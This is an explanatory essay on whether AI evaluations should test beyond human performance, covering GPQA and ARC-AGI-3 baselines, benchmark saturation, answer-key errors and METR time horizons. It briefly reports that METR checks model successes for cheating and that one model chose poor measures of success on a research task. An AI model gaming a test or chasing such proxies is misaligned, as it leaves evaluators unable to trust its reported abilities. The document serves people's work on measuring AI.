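# Should AI capability and safety evaluations test behaviour beyond human performance levels?

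## Human baselines and why tests stop telling systems apart

An AI evaluation is a set of tasks for an AI system, with a rule for scoring the results. Companies use evaluations to compare models and decide what to release, and governments use them to judge what malicious users could do with a model. People can do most of the tasks and check the answers. The leading systems now get close to full marks on many of these tests, and in mathematics they have solved problems that no person had solved. Evaluators disagree about whether tests have to go beyond human performance, whether anyone could score such tests, and how much they would cost.

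A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets testers compare systems. Benchmarks have influenced the field for decades. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes a 1987 speech benchmark from the US defence research agency DARPA, on which the best AI did no better than simple statistical methods. The result contributed to a long slump in funding. In 2012 a neural network beat its rivals on ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark, and funding and interest returned.

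### What the tests are for

A capability evaluation measures what a system can do when it tries and has good conditions. To create those conditions, testers have to write suitable prompts and build a harness, the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and budget. Without this work, they can badly misjudge a model, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

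A safety evaluation measures whether a system could cause serious harm, or whether it behaves as intended. Safety evaluations overlap a good deal with capability evaluations. For example, testers mostly measure how well a model hacks to find out whether it could help someone break into a company's network. Some developers have set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they say they will apply stronger safeguards, and they use evaluations to check whether a model has reached one. Other safety tests have little to do with skill. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and uplift studies, which compare people using a model with people using other tools, such as internet search.

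Most benchmarks depend on an answer key, and until recently the people who wrote the key knew more about the subject than the system being tested.

### Which people, how long, and with what tools

Testers often compare a system's score with a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks, given stated time limits and tools. The baseline changes with the group chosen, sometimes by a lot.

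GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) is a good example. David Rein and colleagues built it in late 2023 from 448 four-option questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people who held or were pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% right. Highly skilled people from other fields got 34%, despite spending more than half an hour on average with unrestricted web access. Random guessing would score 25%. A system that scored 50% was therefore well above the people from other fields and well below those in the relevant field. Neither group was the best in the world, and the people from other fields would presumably have done better with a month and some textbooks.

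Human baselines are also sometimes reported for a different set of questions from the one they were measured on. Most testers now use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, an independent testing company's regularly updated table of scores, lists the 65% expert and 34% non-expert baselines beside the Diamond results, but those figures are for the full set. The 65% can't be the expert checkers' score on Diamond, because a question was included only if both of them had answered it correctly.

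The same mistake occurs with ARC-AGI, an older benchmark of visual puzzles. The post *Superhuman isn't well specified* compared the 87.5% scored by OpenAI's o3 model with a little over 75% for the average online worker. A commenter replied that workers averaged about 76% on the practice puzzles and only about 64% on the evaluation puzzles. In chess, the human range is so wide that "human level" could refer to very different levels of skill. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts beginners at about 800 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their game results, and the best human on record at 2882. Programs took roughly 49 years to cross that range.

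For these reasons, *superhuman* should mean better than the best people at a given task, under stated time limits and with stated tools. A system that is superhuman at one task may not be at another. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological safety tests, asks developers to state how many people took part in a baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited and how their test differed from the model's. A developer with no baseline has to explain why a human comparison would be inappropriate or infeasible.

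### Ability, difficulty and the ceiling

Specialists in educational testing have long used a simple formula for the chance that a given person answers a given question. AI evaluators have borrowed it. Each system gets a number for its ability, each question gets a number for its difficulty on the same scale, and the chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. It rises towards 100% as ability increases and falls towards zero as ability decreases. The result is an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and flat at both ends.

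Suppose a test has 100 equally difficult questions, and two systems have abilities 4 and 6 units above that difficulty. The table gives their expected scores on this test and after the testers write harder questions.

| Questions | Weaker system | Stronger system | Gap | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.2% | 99.8% | 1.6 points | 1.4 points |
| 5 units harder | 26.9% | 73.1% | 46.2 points | 6.3 points |
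| 10 units harder | 0.2% | 1.8% | 1.6 points | 1.4 points |

The standard error is the amount by which luck typically shifts the gap. On the original questions the gap is about one standard error, so a tester would have little reason to think it reflects a real difference. Every row compares the same two systems, which are two units of ability apart, but only the middle test shows that difference clearly. It would take about 4,500 of the original easy questions to separate the two systems as clearly as 100 of the harder ones do.

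Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted a version of this curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models and give an example of each flat end. GPT and its much better successor GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both come close to full marks on WinoGrande, an old language test. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, build the same point into an economic model, in which a question is most informative when its difficulty matches the ability of the leading systems. They also argue that such questions get steeply more expensive as systems improve, because fewer experts can write them. The steep rise is an assumption of their model, though a plausible one.

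A test's ceiling is the score above which it can no longer separate better systems from worse ones, and a benchmark is saturated when the leading systems have reached that score. GPQA Diamond is saturated. GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% and 96.1% in two different settings, and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 95.3%. The one-point gap between the two models' best scores is about two of the test's 198 questions, or about half the standard error of the gap by the simple formula. Vals AI, another testing company, has labelled its *GPQA Diamond* page "archived" and no longer runs the test on new models.

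A test can keep separating systems after they pass the human baseline, as GPQA did for a long while after they overtook the experts' 65%. For this reason, and because human baselines are often missing or measured inconsistently, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, leave human scores out of their definition of saturation. They compared the top five scores on each of 60 language benchmarks and rated 29 as highly or very highly saturated. That count depends on a generous allowance for noise. For a 1,000-question test with scores near 90%, their default settings give the "high" rating when the top five scores lie within about 4.5 points of each other; allowing only for ordinary sampling error would reduce that range to 0.8 of a point. A test can also get the "high" rating when all the leading models are stuck at the same low score. Still, few people who build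 benchmarks would dispute the trend towards saturation.

Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at the research group Epoch AI, does not think saturation is such a disaster. On the group's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, he points out that GPQA lasted about two years, and that a full score is still informative because a system that earns one will probably answer a self-contained graduate-level science question correctly. That seems right, but a full score gives only a lower bound on a system's ability. This is enough for someone choosing a model to help with chemistry homework, but a safety evaluator usually wants an upper bound, because the reassuring result is that the system cannot do more than a certain amount. A test cannot show this once the system gets full marks.

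### Errors in the answer key

The highest score a system can earn by answering correctly is usually below 100%, because answer keys contain errors. If the key is wrong on five questions out of 100, a system that answers every question correctly scores 95, and a system that gives the key's wrong answers scores higher. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes this problem in MMLU, a broad knowledge test from 2020. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so scores earned by answering correctly stop near 93%. Leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and companies have stopped reporting their MMLU scores.

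Wrong answer keys are one fault of this kind. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes others, such as questions with two defensible readings and automatic graders that reject a correct answer because of its format.

Harder questions tend to make this worse, since fewer people can catch a mistake. Professional mathematicians wrote the answer key for Epoch AI's FrontierMath. When Epoch AI published *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and allowed for 10% to be safe. In May 2026, a note on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the several hundred problems and removed 12, according to the changelog of *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

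In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the US standards agency NIST estimated the difficulty of each GPQA Diamond question from the answers of 22 models. The estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. Either the labels were poor or different questions are hard for people and for models. If the second explanation is right, making a test harder for experts may not make it any harder for models.

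### Questions that nobody can mark

The problem so far has been that tests are too easy, and the usual fix is to write harder questions. People often confuse this with the problem that, for some tasks, nobody can supply the right answer or recognise it when they see it. Either problem can occur without the other. GPQA is too easy for current systems, but specialists know the answers. Planning treatment for a rare cancer may be hard for every system, and nobody may be able to say which of two good plans is better.

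GPQA already shows this problem on a small scale. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used a formula related to the one above to look for faulty keys, and flagged six of the 165 GPQA Diamond questions in its data. Weak models guessed almost at random on these questions, while strong models converged on one plausible option that the key marks wrong. The key may be wrong, or the strong models may all have chosen a wrong answer that the question writer designed to mislead. The audit had to take GPQA's keys as correct because non-experts could not reliably tell which explanation was right. Agreement among models is not enough to tell either. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026), a hand check of three suspect GPQA questions found independent support for a wrong key in only one. Another was ambiguous, and the third repeated one of its wrong options.

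David Manheim argues in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that this difficulty will hide superhuman ability from us in many fields. He imagines designing a test for chess programs in 1970. Mac Hack VI, a program of the time, plays decently but is no match for a grandmaster, so the testers ask grandmasters to grade its moves. The method works for decades because the grandmasters understand chess better than the programs do, and their grades rank the programs in roughly the right order. It begins to fail in the late 1990s, when the moves that grandmasters favour are no longer always the ones that win. Ten years later every serious program is stronger than every human, and the grades are meaningless because programs lose marks for brilliant moves.

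Chess programs can be tested beyond human level because they can play each other, and the result doesn't depend on what a grandmaster thinks of the moves. Medicine has no such contest. Manheim imagines a system that detects a cancer on a scan where no radiologist can see one. Radiologists wrote the answer key, so it counts the detection as a false alarm, and the system's score falls as its detection improves. The diagnosis can be confirmed a year later if the patient develops a visible tumour and someone goes back to check. The problem is worse for treatment, because doctors would reject a drug choice that looked wrong to them and so would never get the evidence that it was right.

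Manheim's argument is aimed at any score that rests on expert opinion, and it is strong there. It is weaker where outcomes can be checked directly. Manheim grants that proofs can be checked and that accident counts show driverless cars to be safer than human drivers. Even the rejected drug could go into a clinical trial, if a hospital would agree to run one. Some cases fall in between, because outcomes exist but are slow, expensive or ethically awkward to collect. In those cases, Manheim seems right to worry that expert graders would mark the system's disagreement with them as a mistake.

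### Epoch AI's recipe

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* declared the usual way of building reasoning tests obsolete, with GPQA as the representative example. These tests used text-only tasks that took an expert a few hours at most, were easy to grade, and were done better by human experts than by machines. The post argues that a new benchmark has to give up at least one of these four features.

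Tests that go beyond text can be cheap to make. Epoch's staff laid out the parts of an IKEA kit, labelled them, and asked models which step of the manual first used each part. The top models scored around 40% on a task that seemed to take people well under half an hour. Without a short time limit, tests can include long runs of strategy games, or software projects such as writing a compiler that matches the ones programmers use every day. Tests without easy grading require paying for human judgement, preferably in fields where professionals already judge such work. For example, the official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad graded AI solutions by the criteria they used for the students.

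Only the remaining option, dropping human superiority, lets a test measure performance beyond human levels. Epoch's example is a set of unsolved mathematics problems, each with a verifier, a program that checks a proposed solution without having to find one. Optimisation tasks work similarly, since a tester can always ask for faster code. Such tests get past the ceiling and still give an objective score, but suitable problems are hard to find, and a handful of them won't yield a neat percentage. A test that gives up both human superiority and easy grading faces Manheim's problem.

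Evaluators hold roughly three views on whether tests should go beyond human performance. Some favour tests that ordinary people can pass, because a task that people can do and machines can't reveals a real gap in the machines' abilities. The puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 follows this idea. Others think tests must go beyond human performance, because a system with the top score on a human-level test may be slightly better than the experts or vastly better, and the difference matters for dangerous skills. A third group thinks evaluators shouldn't compare systems with people, because "human level" depends on the group tested, the time allowed and the tools available, and the tasks that are hard for machines may differ from those that are hard for people.

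## ARC-AGI-3: a test built from tasks that ordinary people can pass

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring a system's intelligence by how little experience it needs to learn an unfamiliar task, rather than by how well it does any particular task. A program can become excellent at Go through millions of practice games, but we can infer little from that about how well it would play a game it had never seen.

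Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds the ARC-AGI benchmarks on this idea. The foundation defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. People are the only general learners we know of, so the foundation looks for tasks that untrained people can pick up quickly and leading models can't do. Any such task is evidence that the models still lack something. Once models do as well as people on one kind of task, the foundation looks for another.

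The first two ARC-AGI tests used static puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds to solve a typical ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about five minutes to solve one from ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles combine several rules.

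Models eventually got good at both, and the foundation suspects that training on similar puzzles was part of the reason. A developer can have a model write new puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the successes, repeating this millions of times. ARC puzzles store each colour as a number. In a test of Google's Gemini 3, the prompt didn't mention ARC or say which number stood for which colour, but the model correctly wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. This is good evidence that Gemini 3's training data included ARC data, though it doesn't show how much this contributed to its score.

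### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and has at most five keys, an undo button and the option of clicking on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help.

Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers avoided numbers, letters and conventions such as green for "go", so that players would need only very basic knowledge, for example that objects persist and unsupported things fall. They also tested the games with software that pressed buttons at random, and aimed for it to win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. They were less strict about the easy first level.

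Anyone can play 25 of the games online. The foundation keeps the other 110 private, half for testing commercial models and half for its annual competition. The private games are harder for both people and machines, and mostly work differently from the public ones. This makes training a model on the public games less useful.

### What "100% solvable by humans" means

The foundation paid members of the public about $130 to try candidate games for 90 minutes at a test centre in San Francisco, plus $5 for each game they solved. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants, and the technical paper reports 486. Each person saw a game only once, and staff asked them to wrap up after 20 minutes. Roughly ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered it for the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level.

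The foundation claims that people can solve 100% of the games because at least two people solved each one, but that doesn't mean most people would. In one public game, bp35, 2 of 14 players finished. The foundation's table for the 25 public games, which are meant to be the easy ones, lists 342 attempts and 145 successes, a pass rate of 42%. In 15 of those games, fewer than half the players finished.

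A game can also pass the admission rule by chance. If only one person in ten could solve a certain game, a panel of ten would contain two or more solvers about 26% of the time. Most of the public games had five or more solvers, which is above the minimum.

The pass rates probably understate what people can do. The median failed attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, so many players seem to have given up long before the 20-minute mark. An extra $5 may have given them little reason to continue. Some of the games are fairly described as "easy for humans", such as r11l, which all ten players solved. For others, it is safer to say that some untrained people can solve them on their first try.

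### How the score works

For each level that a system finishes, the testers divide the human baseline by the number of actions the system took, and then square the result:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished it. Players who got stuck earlier don't count, so on the hardest levels the baseline comes from a few fairly able players. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a system loses no points for thinking longer between moves.

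The table shows the scores against a baseline of 10 actions.

| AI actions | Human actions / AI actions | Squared | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 1.11 | 1.23 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 1.15 |

Squaring increases the penalty for wasted moves. In official runs, the testers also stop a system once it has used five times the baseline, so a solution that needs more moves than that earns nothing.

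The 1.15 limit sensibly keeps one level from outweighing all the others, as could happen if a system found a bug that let it finish a 20-action level in 2 actions. But it also means that a system that needs 9 actions for that level gets the same score as one that needs 5. (The formula printed in the technical paper applies the limit before squaring, which would allow 1.32, but the paper's text and ARC Prize's scoring documentation both give the limit as 1.15.)

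The game score is a weighted average of the level scores, in which level 5 counts five times as much as level 1. It also can't exceed the weighted share of levels finished, so a system that completes only the first four of five levels gets at most 10/15, or 66.7%. The total score is the average over all games and can't exceed 100%, so high scores on some levels can only make up for low scores on others. A system that matches the baseline on every level scores 100%, and so does one that needs half as many actions. Because the test's ceiling is set at the median successful player, the score can't measure how far a system exceeds people.

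### From under 1% to 99.9% in six months

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the leading models, at 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined why the next generation of models still failed. Most often, a model noticed something true, such as that a certain key rotated an object, but then built a false theory of the game around it.

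Part of the trouble was that the official harness discarded a model's reasoning after every move, keeping only the notes in its visible reply. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when the company let it keep its reasoning and turned on compaction, which condenses a long history so that the model can go on using it. The model also finished all six levels of cd82, a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. Eight of the eleven people who tried cd82 had solved it.

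In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored at best 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% in a second harness, the provider adapter, which preserves the model's reasoning in much the same way. The two scores came from different settings for how much the model reasons. At the setting that produced the 99.9%, it scored 54.8% in the standard harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model reduced each game to a few logical rules, which it wrote in its own shorthand.

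The foundation now publishes both scores. It defends the standard harness because every company's model gets the same interface, and because it thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with its own notes. The people in the study had no notepad, but they remembered what they had been thinking one move earlier. The adapter result seems the better guide to capability, because a capability evaluation is supposed to give a system good conditions.

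The foundation had a good reason to be wary of harnesses. Researchers at Duke University built one with a few of the public games in mind. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. This is a strong objection to software tuned to particular games, but a much weaker one to memory settings that a company offers to all its customers.

By December the adapter scores were bunched near the top, while the standard ones were still spread out. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives these figures:

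| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The standard harness can still separate these models, but it partly measures how well they take notes. Good results also no longer require a leading company's model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system, built on an open model, that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard while running on one graphics card with no internet access.

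### Better than which people?

With the adapter and the most reasoning, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. It scored 98.6%. A system that exactly matched the baseline on every level would have scored 100%, despite using about twice as many actions as GPT-6 Astra.

The foundation published the action counts separately, so anyone can see what the score leaves out. It could also rank systems by these counts, which would extend the scale for a while. But every level requires a minimum number of moves, even from a player who already knows the rules, and the best systems would eventually cluster near that minimum.

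These results don't show that the model can beat the best people. The baseline is the median of a handful of successful players on their first try, and the foundation didn't choose them for their skill at puzzles. Keen puzzle-gamers might do much better. The result also depends on counting only moves and not cost. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while the participants' fee came to about $13 per game attempted.

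Until April 2026, the baseline was the second-best player's action count, and no level could score above 100%. The foundation found that one lucky early choice in a game could decide who set that baseline, so it switched to the median player's count and raised the limit to 115%. If the second-best player finished a level in 10 actions and the median player took 15, a system that took 15 would have scored 44% under the old rule and would score 100% now.

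The foundation put the net effect at about half a percentage point for both people and AI. It may be larger for a system that finishes nearly every level, since the leading models at the time finished hardly any. The change can't account for a rise from under 1% to 99.9%, but it makes a score of 100% easier to reach than it was at launch. Comparing scores from before and after April therefore requires knowing which rule the testers used.

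### Why test what people can already do?

These tests are attractive partly because their answers are certain. A game that two members of the public have finished clearly has a solution, and the game's code determines whether a system has won. FrontierMath's answer key, by contrast, contained many errors. Anyone can watch a replay of an ARC game and see where the model went wrong, so a politician or journalist doesn't have to take an expert's word for it. Ordinary people are also much easier to recruit for a baseline than specialists.

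The other main argument is that failures on easy tasks matter when people use these systems. Google DeepMind released a benchmark to test for such failures in November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes its 544 simple questions, many of them about pictures. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a photo have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four closely related versions, and the testers ask each one repeatedly.

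The top five of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Given four tries, they could solve every family. The same five averaged only 85.8% on the strictest score, which requires a model to be right consistently across repeated runs and related versions. Some drop is inevitable, because a system that is right 97% of the time, with errors falling at random, will make at least one mistake in about one in nine sets of four answers. Such errors are a serious problem for a company that wants to run thousands of these steps unsupervised, and a single-try score of 97% makes the problem easy to overlook.

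Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, names GPT-6.2 Astra as the best model, at 92.4%. The same model scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter, so a perfect score on one test that ordinary people can pass doesn't rule out failures on another.

Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also required that a failure by a leading model would look absurd. This is a reasonable way to find weaknesses, but these figures don't measure how often models fail on easy questions in general or how often users will run into these weaknesses.

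The gap between people and models has narrowed on SimpleBench, an older test of everyday reasoning. It has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about things like where objects end up and how people behave, including some trick questions. Nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%, which shows that people get easy questions wrong too. A sentence on the SimpleBench site, now crossed out, reported that this average beat every model tested, the best being Claude Fable at 81.9%. With only nine people in the baseline, a two-point difference means little.

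In May 2026, six months before Humanity's First Exam came out, Epoch AI argued that failures of this kind were getting harder to find and probably didn't matter much in practice. Its examples included models that advised walking to a nearby car wash to get the car cleaned. Epoch AI compared such mistakes to human cognitive biases, which often come from not thinking carefully enough, and suspected that a model that made one during a larger task would often catch it later. On this view, the tests are mainly useful for rebutting claims that AI never makes mistakes.

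Epoch AI is probably right about many of the text questions. Its argument is weaker for images, which caused 73% of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped far less with images than with text and symbols. If a model misreads a meter in a photo, thinking longer about the wrong number may not help. Whether models catch such errors during long jobs has to be tested, and Epoch AI offers its answer only as a suspicion.

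The claim that such failures are becoming rarer looks stronger. Google is now offering the public $50,000 in prizes for finding simple tasks that the leading models still fail (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). ARC-AGI-1 remained useful for about five years, while scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to 99.9% (with the adapter) in about six months.

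ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, and Faisal reports that it will test invention, with tasks that call for new ideas. It isn't obvious how the foundation could keep its old admission rule for such a test. Two strangers out of ten can often work out a small video game in 20 minutes, but most people would struggle to invent something in that time. If the foundation drops the rule, ARC-AGI-4 will be more like benchmarks made of unsolved problems than like the earlier ARC tests.

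## Measuring AI by human populations and human working time

A system earns full marks on ARC-AGI-3 by matching the median successful player on every level, and playing better doesn't raise its score. Two other projects use people as a unit of measurement rather than a pass mark, so their scales extend well past the typical person. One rates a task by how few people in the world could do it, and the other by how long it takes a skilled professional.

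### How few people could do it

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, give each task a level based on p, the share of the world population that would succeed at it:

level = −log_B(p)

With each step up in level, the share of people who can do a task shrinks by a factor of B, the base. If B is 10, a task that one person in ten can do is at level 1, and a task that one in a thousand can do is at level 3.

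A single level would hide differences between abilities, because a person or a model can be good at logic and bad at judging distances. The team therefore uses ADeLe, a set of written rubrics from 2025 that covers 18 dimensions, including logical reasoning, verbal comprehension, understanding other people's minds and five kinds of knowledge. A language model rates how much of each dimension a test question requires, from 0 to 5 or more. A system can then get a separate level on each dimension, which is more informative than saying it has reached "human level".

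The rubrics describe difficulty in words, so the team connected them with p by collecting questions with known human success rates from five sources. PISA and TIMSS are international school tests, and ICAR is a free collection of reasoning puzzles. The other two are a two-minute reasoning test from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and ReliabilityBench, a set of 401 questions that 189 people in the US and UK answered. None of the groups who took these tests resembles the world population. PISA tests 15-year-olds who are in school, and the UK Biobank participants were between 40 and 69 when they joined.

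The team asked language models to estimate the success rate on each question for a random person anywhere in the world. Each prompt contained the question, its answer, a description of the people who took the test and their success rate. In one PISA question, students had to work out a man's walking speed from the length of his steps, and 19% got it right. To extend that figure to everyone, a model had to allow for adults who have forgotten algebra, children who haven't learned it yet and people who never went to school.

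Nobody has given these questions to a random sample of humanity, so the team couldn't check the estimates directly. Instead, it tested the models on a smaller version of the problem, giving them the success rate of one subgroup, such as the older participants, and asking for the rate among everyone who took the test, which the team already knew.

This worked well on ICAR. The five models were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 for reusing the subgroup's rate. On TIMSS they were off by 12 to 16 points, and their predictions had a correlation of only about 0.5 to 0.7 with the true rates, lower than the roughly 0.83 for the subgroup rates without the models' adjustments.

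Romero and colleagues attribute the poor result to the wider range of content and countries in TIMSS, and think better models could close the gap. They may be right, but the models already had trouble going from one group of pupils to all the pupils in a study, and going from pupils to everyone alive is a much larger step.

### Where the levels end

In the original rubrics, the base B was assumed to be 10 on every dimension. When the team compared the rubric levels with the estimated success rates, it got very different bases. The table shows what these bases imply for a world population of 8.2 billion.

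| Dimension | Base | People who succeed at level 3 | Level of a task only one person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume (length of the task) | 32 | 1 in 33,000 | 6.6 |
| Attention | 17 | 1 in 4,900 | 8.1 |
| Original assumption | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 9.9 |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | 1 in 300 | 12.0 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 1 in 130 | 14.0 |

For comprehension and spatial reasoning, the base was about 1, so questions with higher rubric levels were hardly any harder for people. For understanding other minds, questions with higher levels appeared easier, though the team had few hard questions to judge from. The scale therefore doesn't yet have the common unit its designers want.

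As the last column shows, a task nobody can do has no level on the scale, because p is zero and zero has no logarithm. Direct measurement becomes impractical long before p reaches zero. With B = 10, a random sample of 100,000 people would contain about one who could do a level-5 task, and it would take about 100 million people to see ten successes at level 7. A four-option multiple-choice question normally can't rise above level 0.6, however hard it is, because about a quarter of people would get it right by guessing.

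A task can also be rare without being difficult. If only ten people know the name of a farmer's dog, naming the dog is a task at about level 8.9.

Romero and colleagues compare their approach to using the average human foot as a unit of length, which can measure things much longer than any foot. This works for length because we can mark off one foot after another. Difficulties don't add up in the same way, since two level-5 tasks don't make a level-10 task. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the scale can extend beyond human ability. Someone could write a rubric for a level that no human has reached, but no human success rate would show that the level was in the right place.

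### How long a person takes

One of the 18 dimensions, volume, reflects how long a competent person would need for a task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses working time as its whole scale. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that a model completes with 50% success. The horizon measures human time, so a model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in a few minutes.

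METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. They have about five years of relevant experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the length is four hours. The model then attempts each task six times, and staff check suspicious successes for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results, which we can write as

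P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^s)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the task's human time, h is the model's horizon, and s controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is the ability and difficulty model again, with difficulty measured by the logarithm of human time.

Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and s is 1. The model has an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task, a 50% chance of completing a two-hour task and an 11% chance of completing a 16-hour task. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which would be half an hour for this model.

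METR advises thinking of a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire or freelancer, because the people who do its tasks have little background knowledge of the project. Someone who knew the code well might need much less time. The tasks are also self-contained, and software can score them. METR expects time horizons to differ by orders of magnitude between kinds of work.

The original paper found that the horizons doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, METR put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, using a larger set of tasks.

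### Running out of long tasks

By early 2026, the best models were finishing most of METR's tasks. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

The interval is so wide because METR had few long tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks took 16 hours or more, according to the news site The Decoder. Suppose a model's horizon depended only on five 20-hour tasks, and s was 1. Its horizon would be about 13 hours if it solved two of them and 30 hours if it solved three.

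In May 2026, METR published its result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and described the model's horizon as "at the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks". It added a warning to its website that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and it doesn't give precise figures above that length.

The next models made the problem worse. In June, METR gave Claude Mythos 5 a set of 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper bound on the model's abilities. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR couldn't establish a bound. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model sometimes misread subtle instructions and, on an open-ended research task, chose poor measures of success to pursue.

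METR reported in November that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. It based this judgement mainly on information from Anthropic and on one task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, which involves training a small language model quickly. METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development, but said it was uncertain. In this case, the time horizon is of little help to a safety evaluator who wants an upper bound on capability.

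The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, which METR did in November. In the update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that models are quickly getting better at the skills AI research requires, and that measuring those skills is becoming more difficult. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes some of the new tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Even so, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now rated "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

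Longer tasks extend the scale, but evaluators have to find out how long they take people. METR lacks reliable human times for some tasks, so it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks. Cotra notes that this happens more often with long tasks, which matter most for the newest models.

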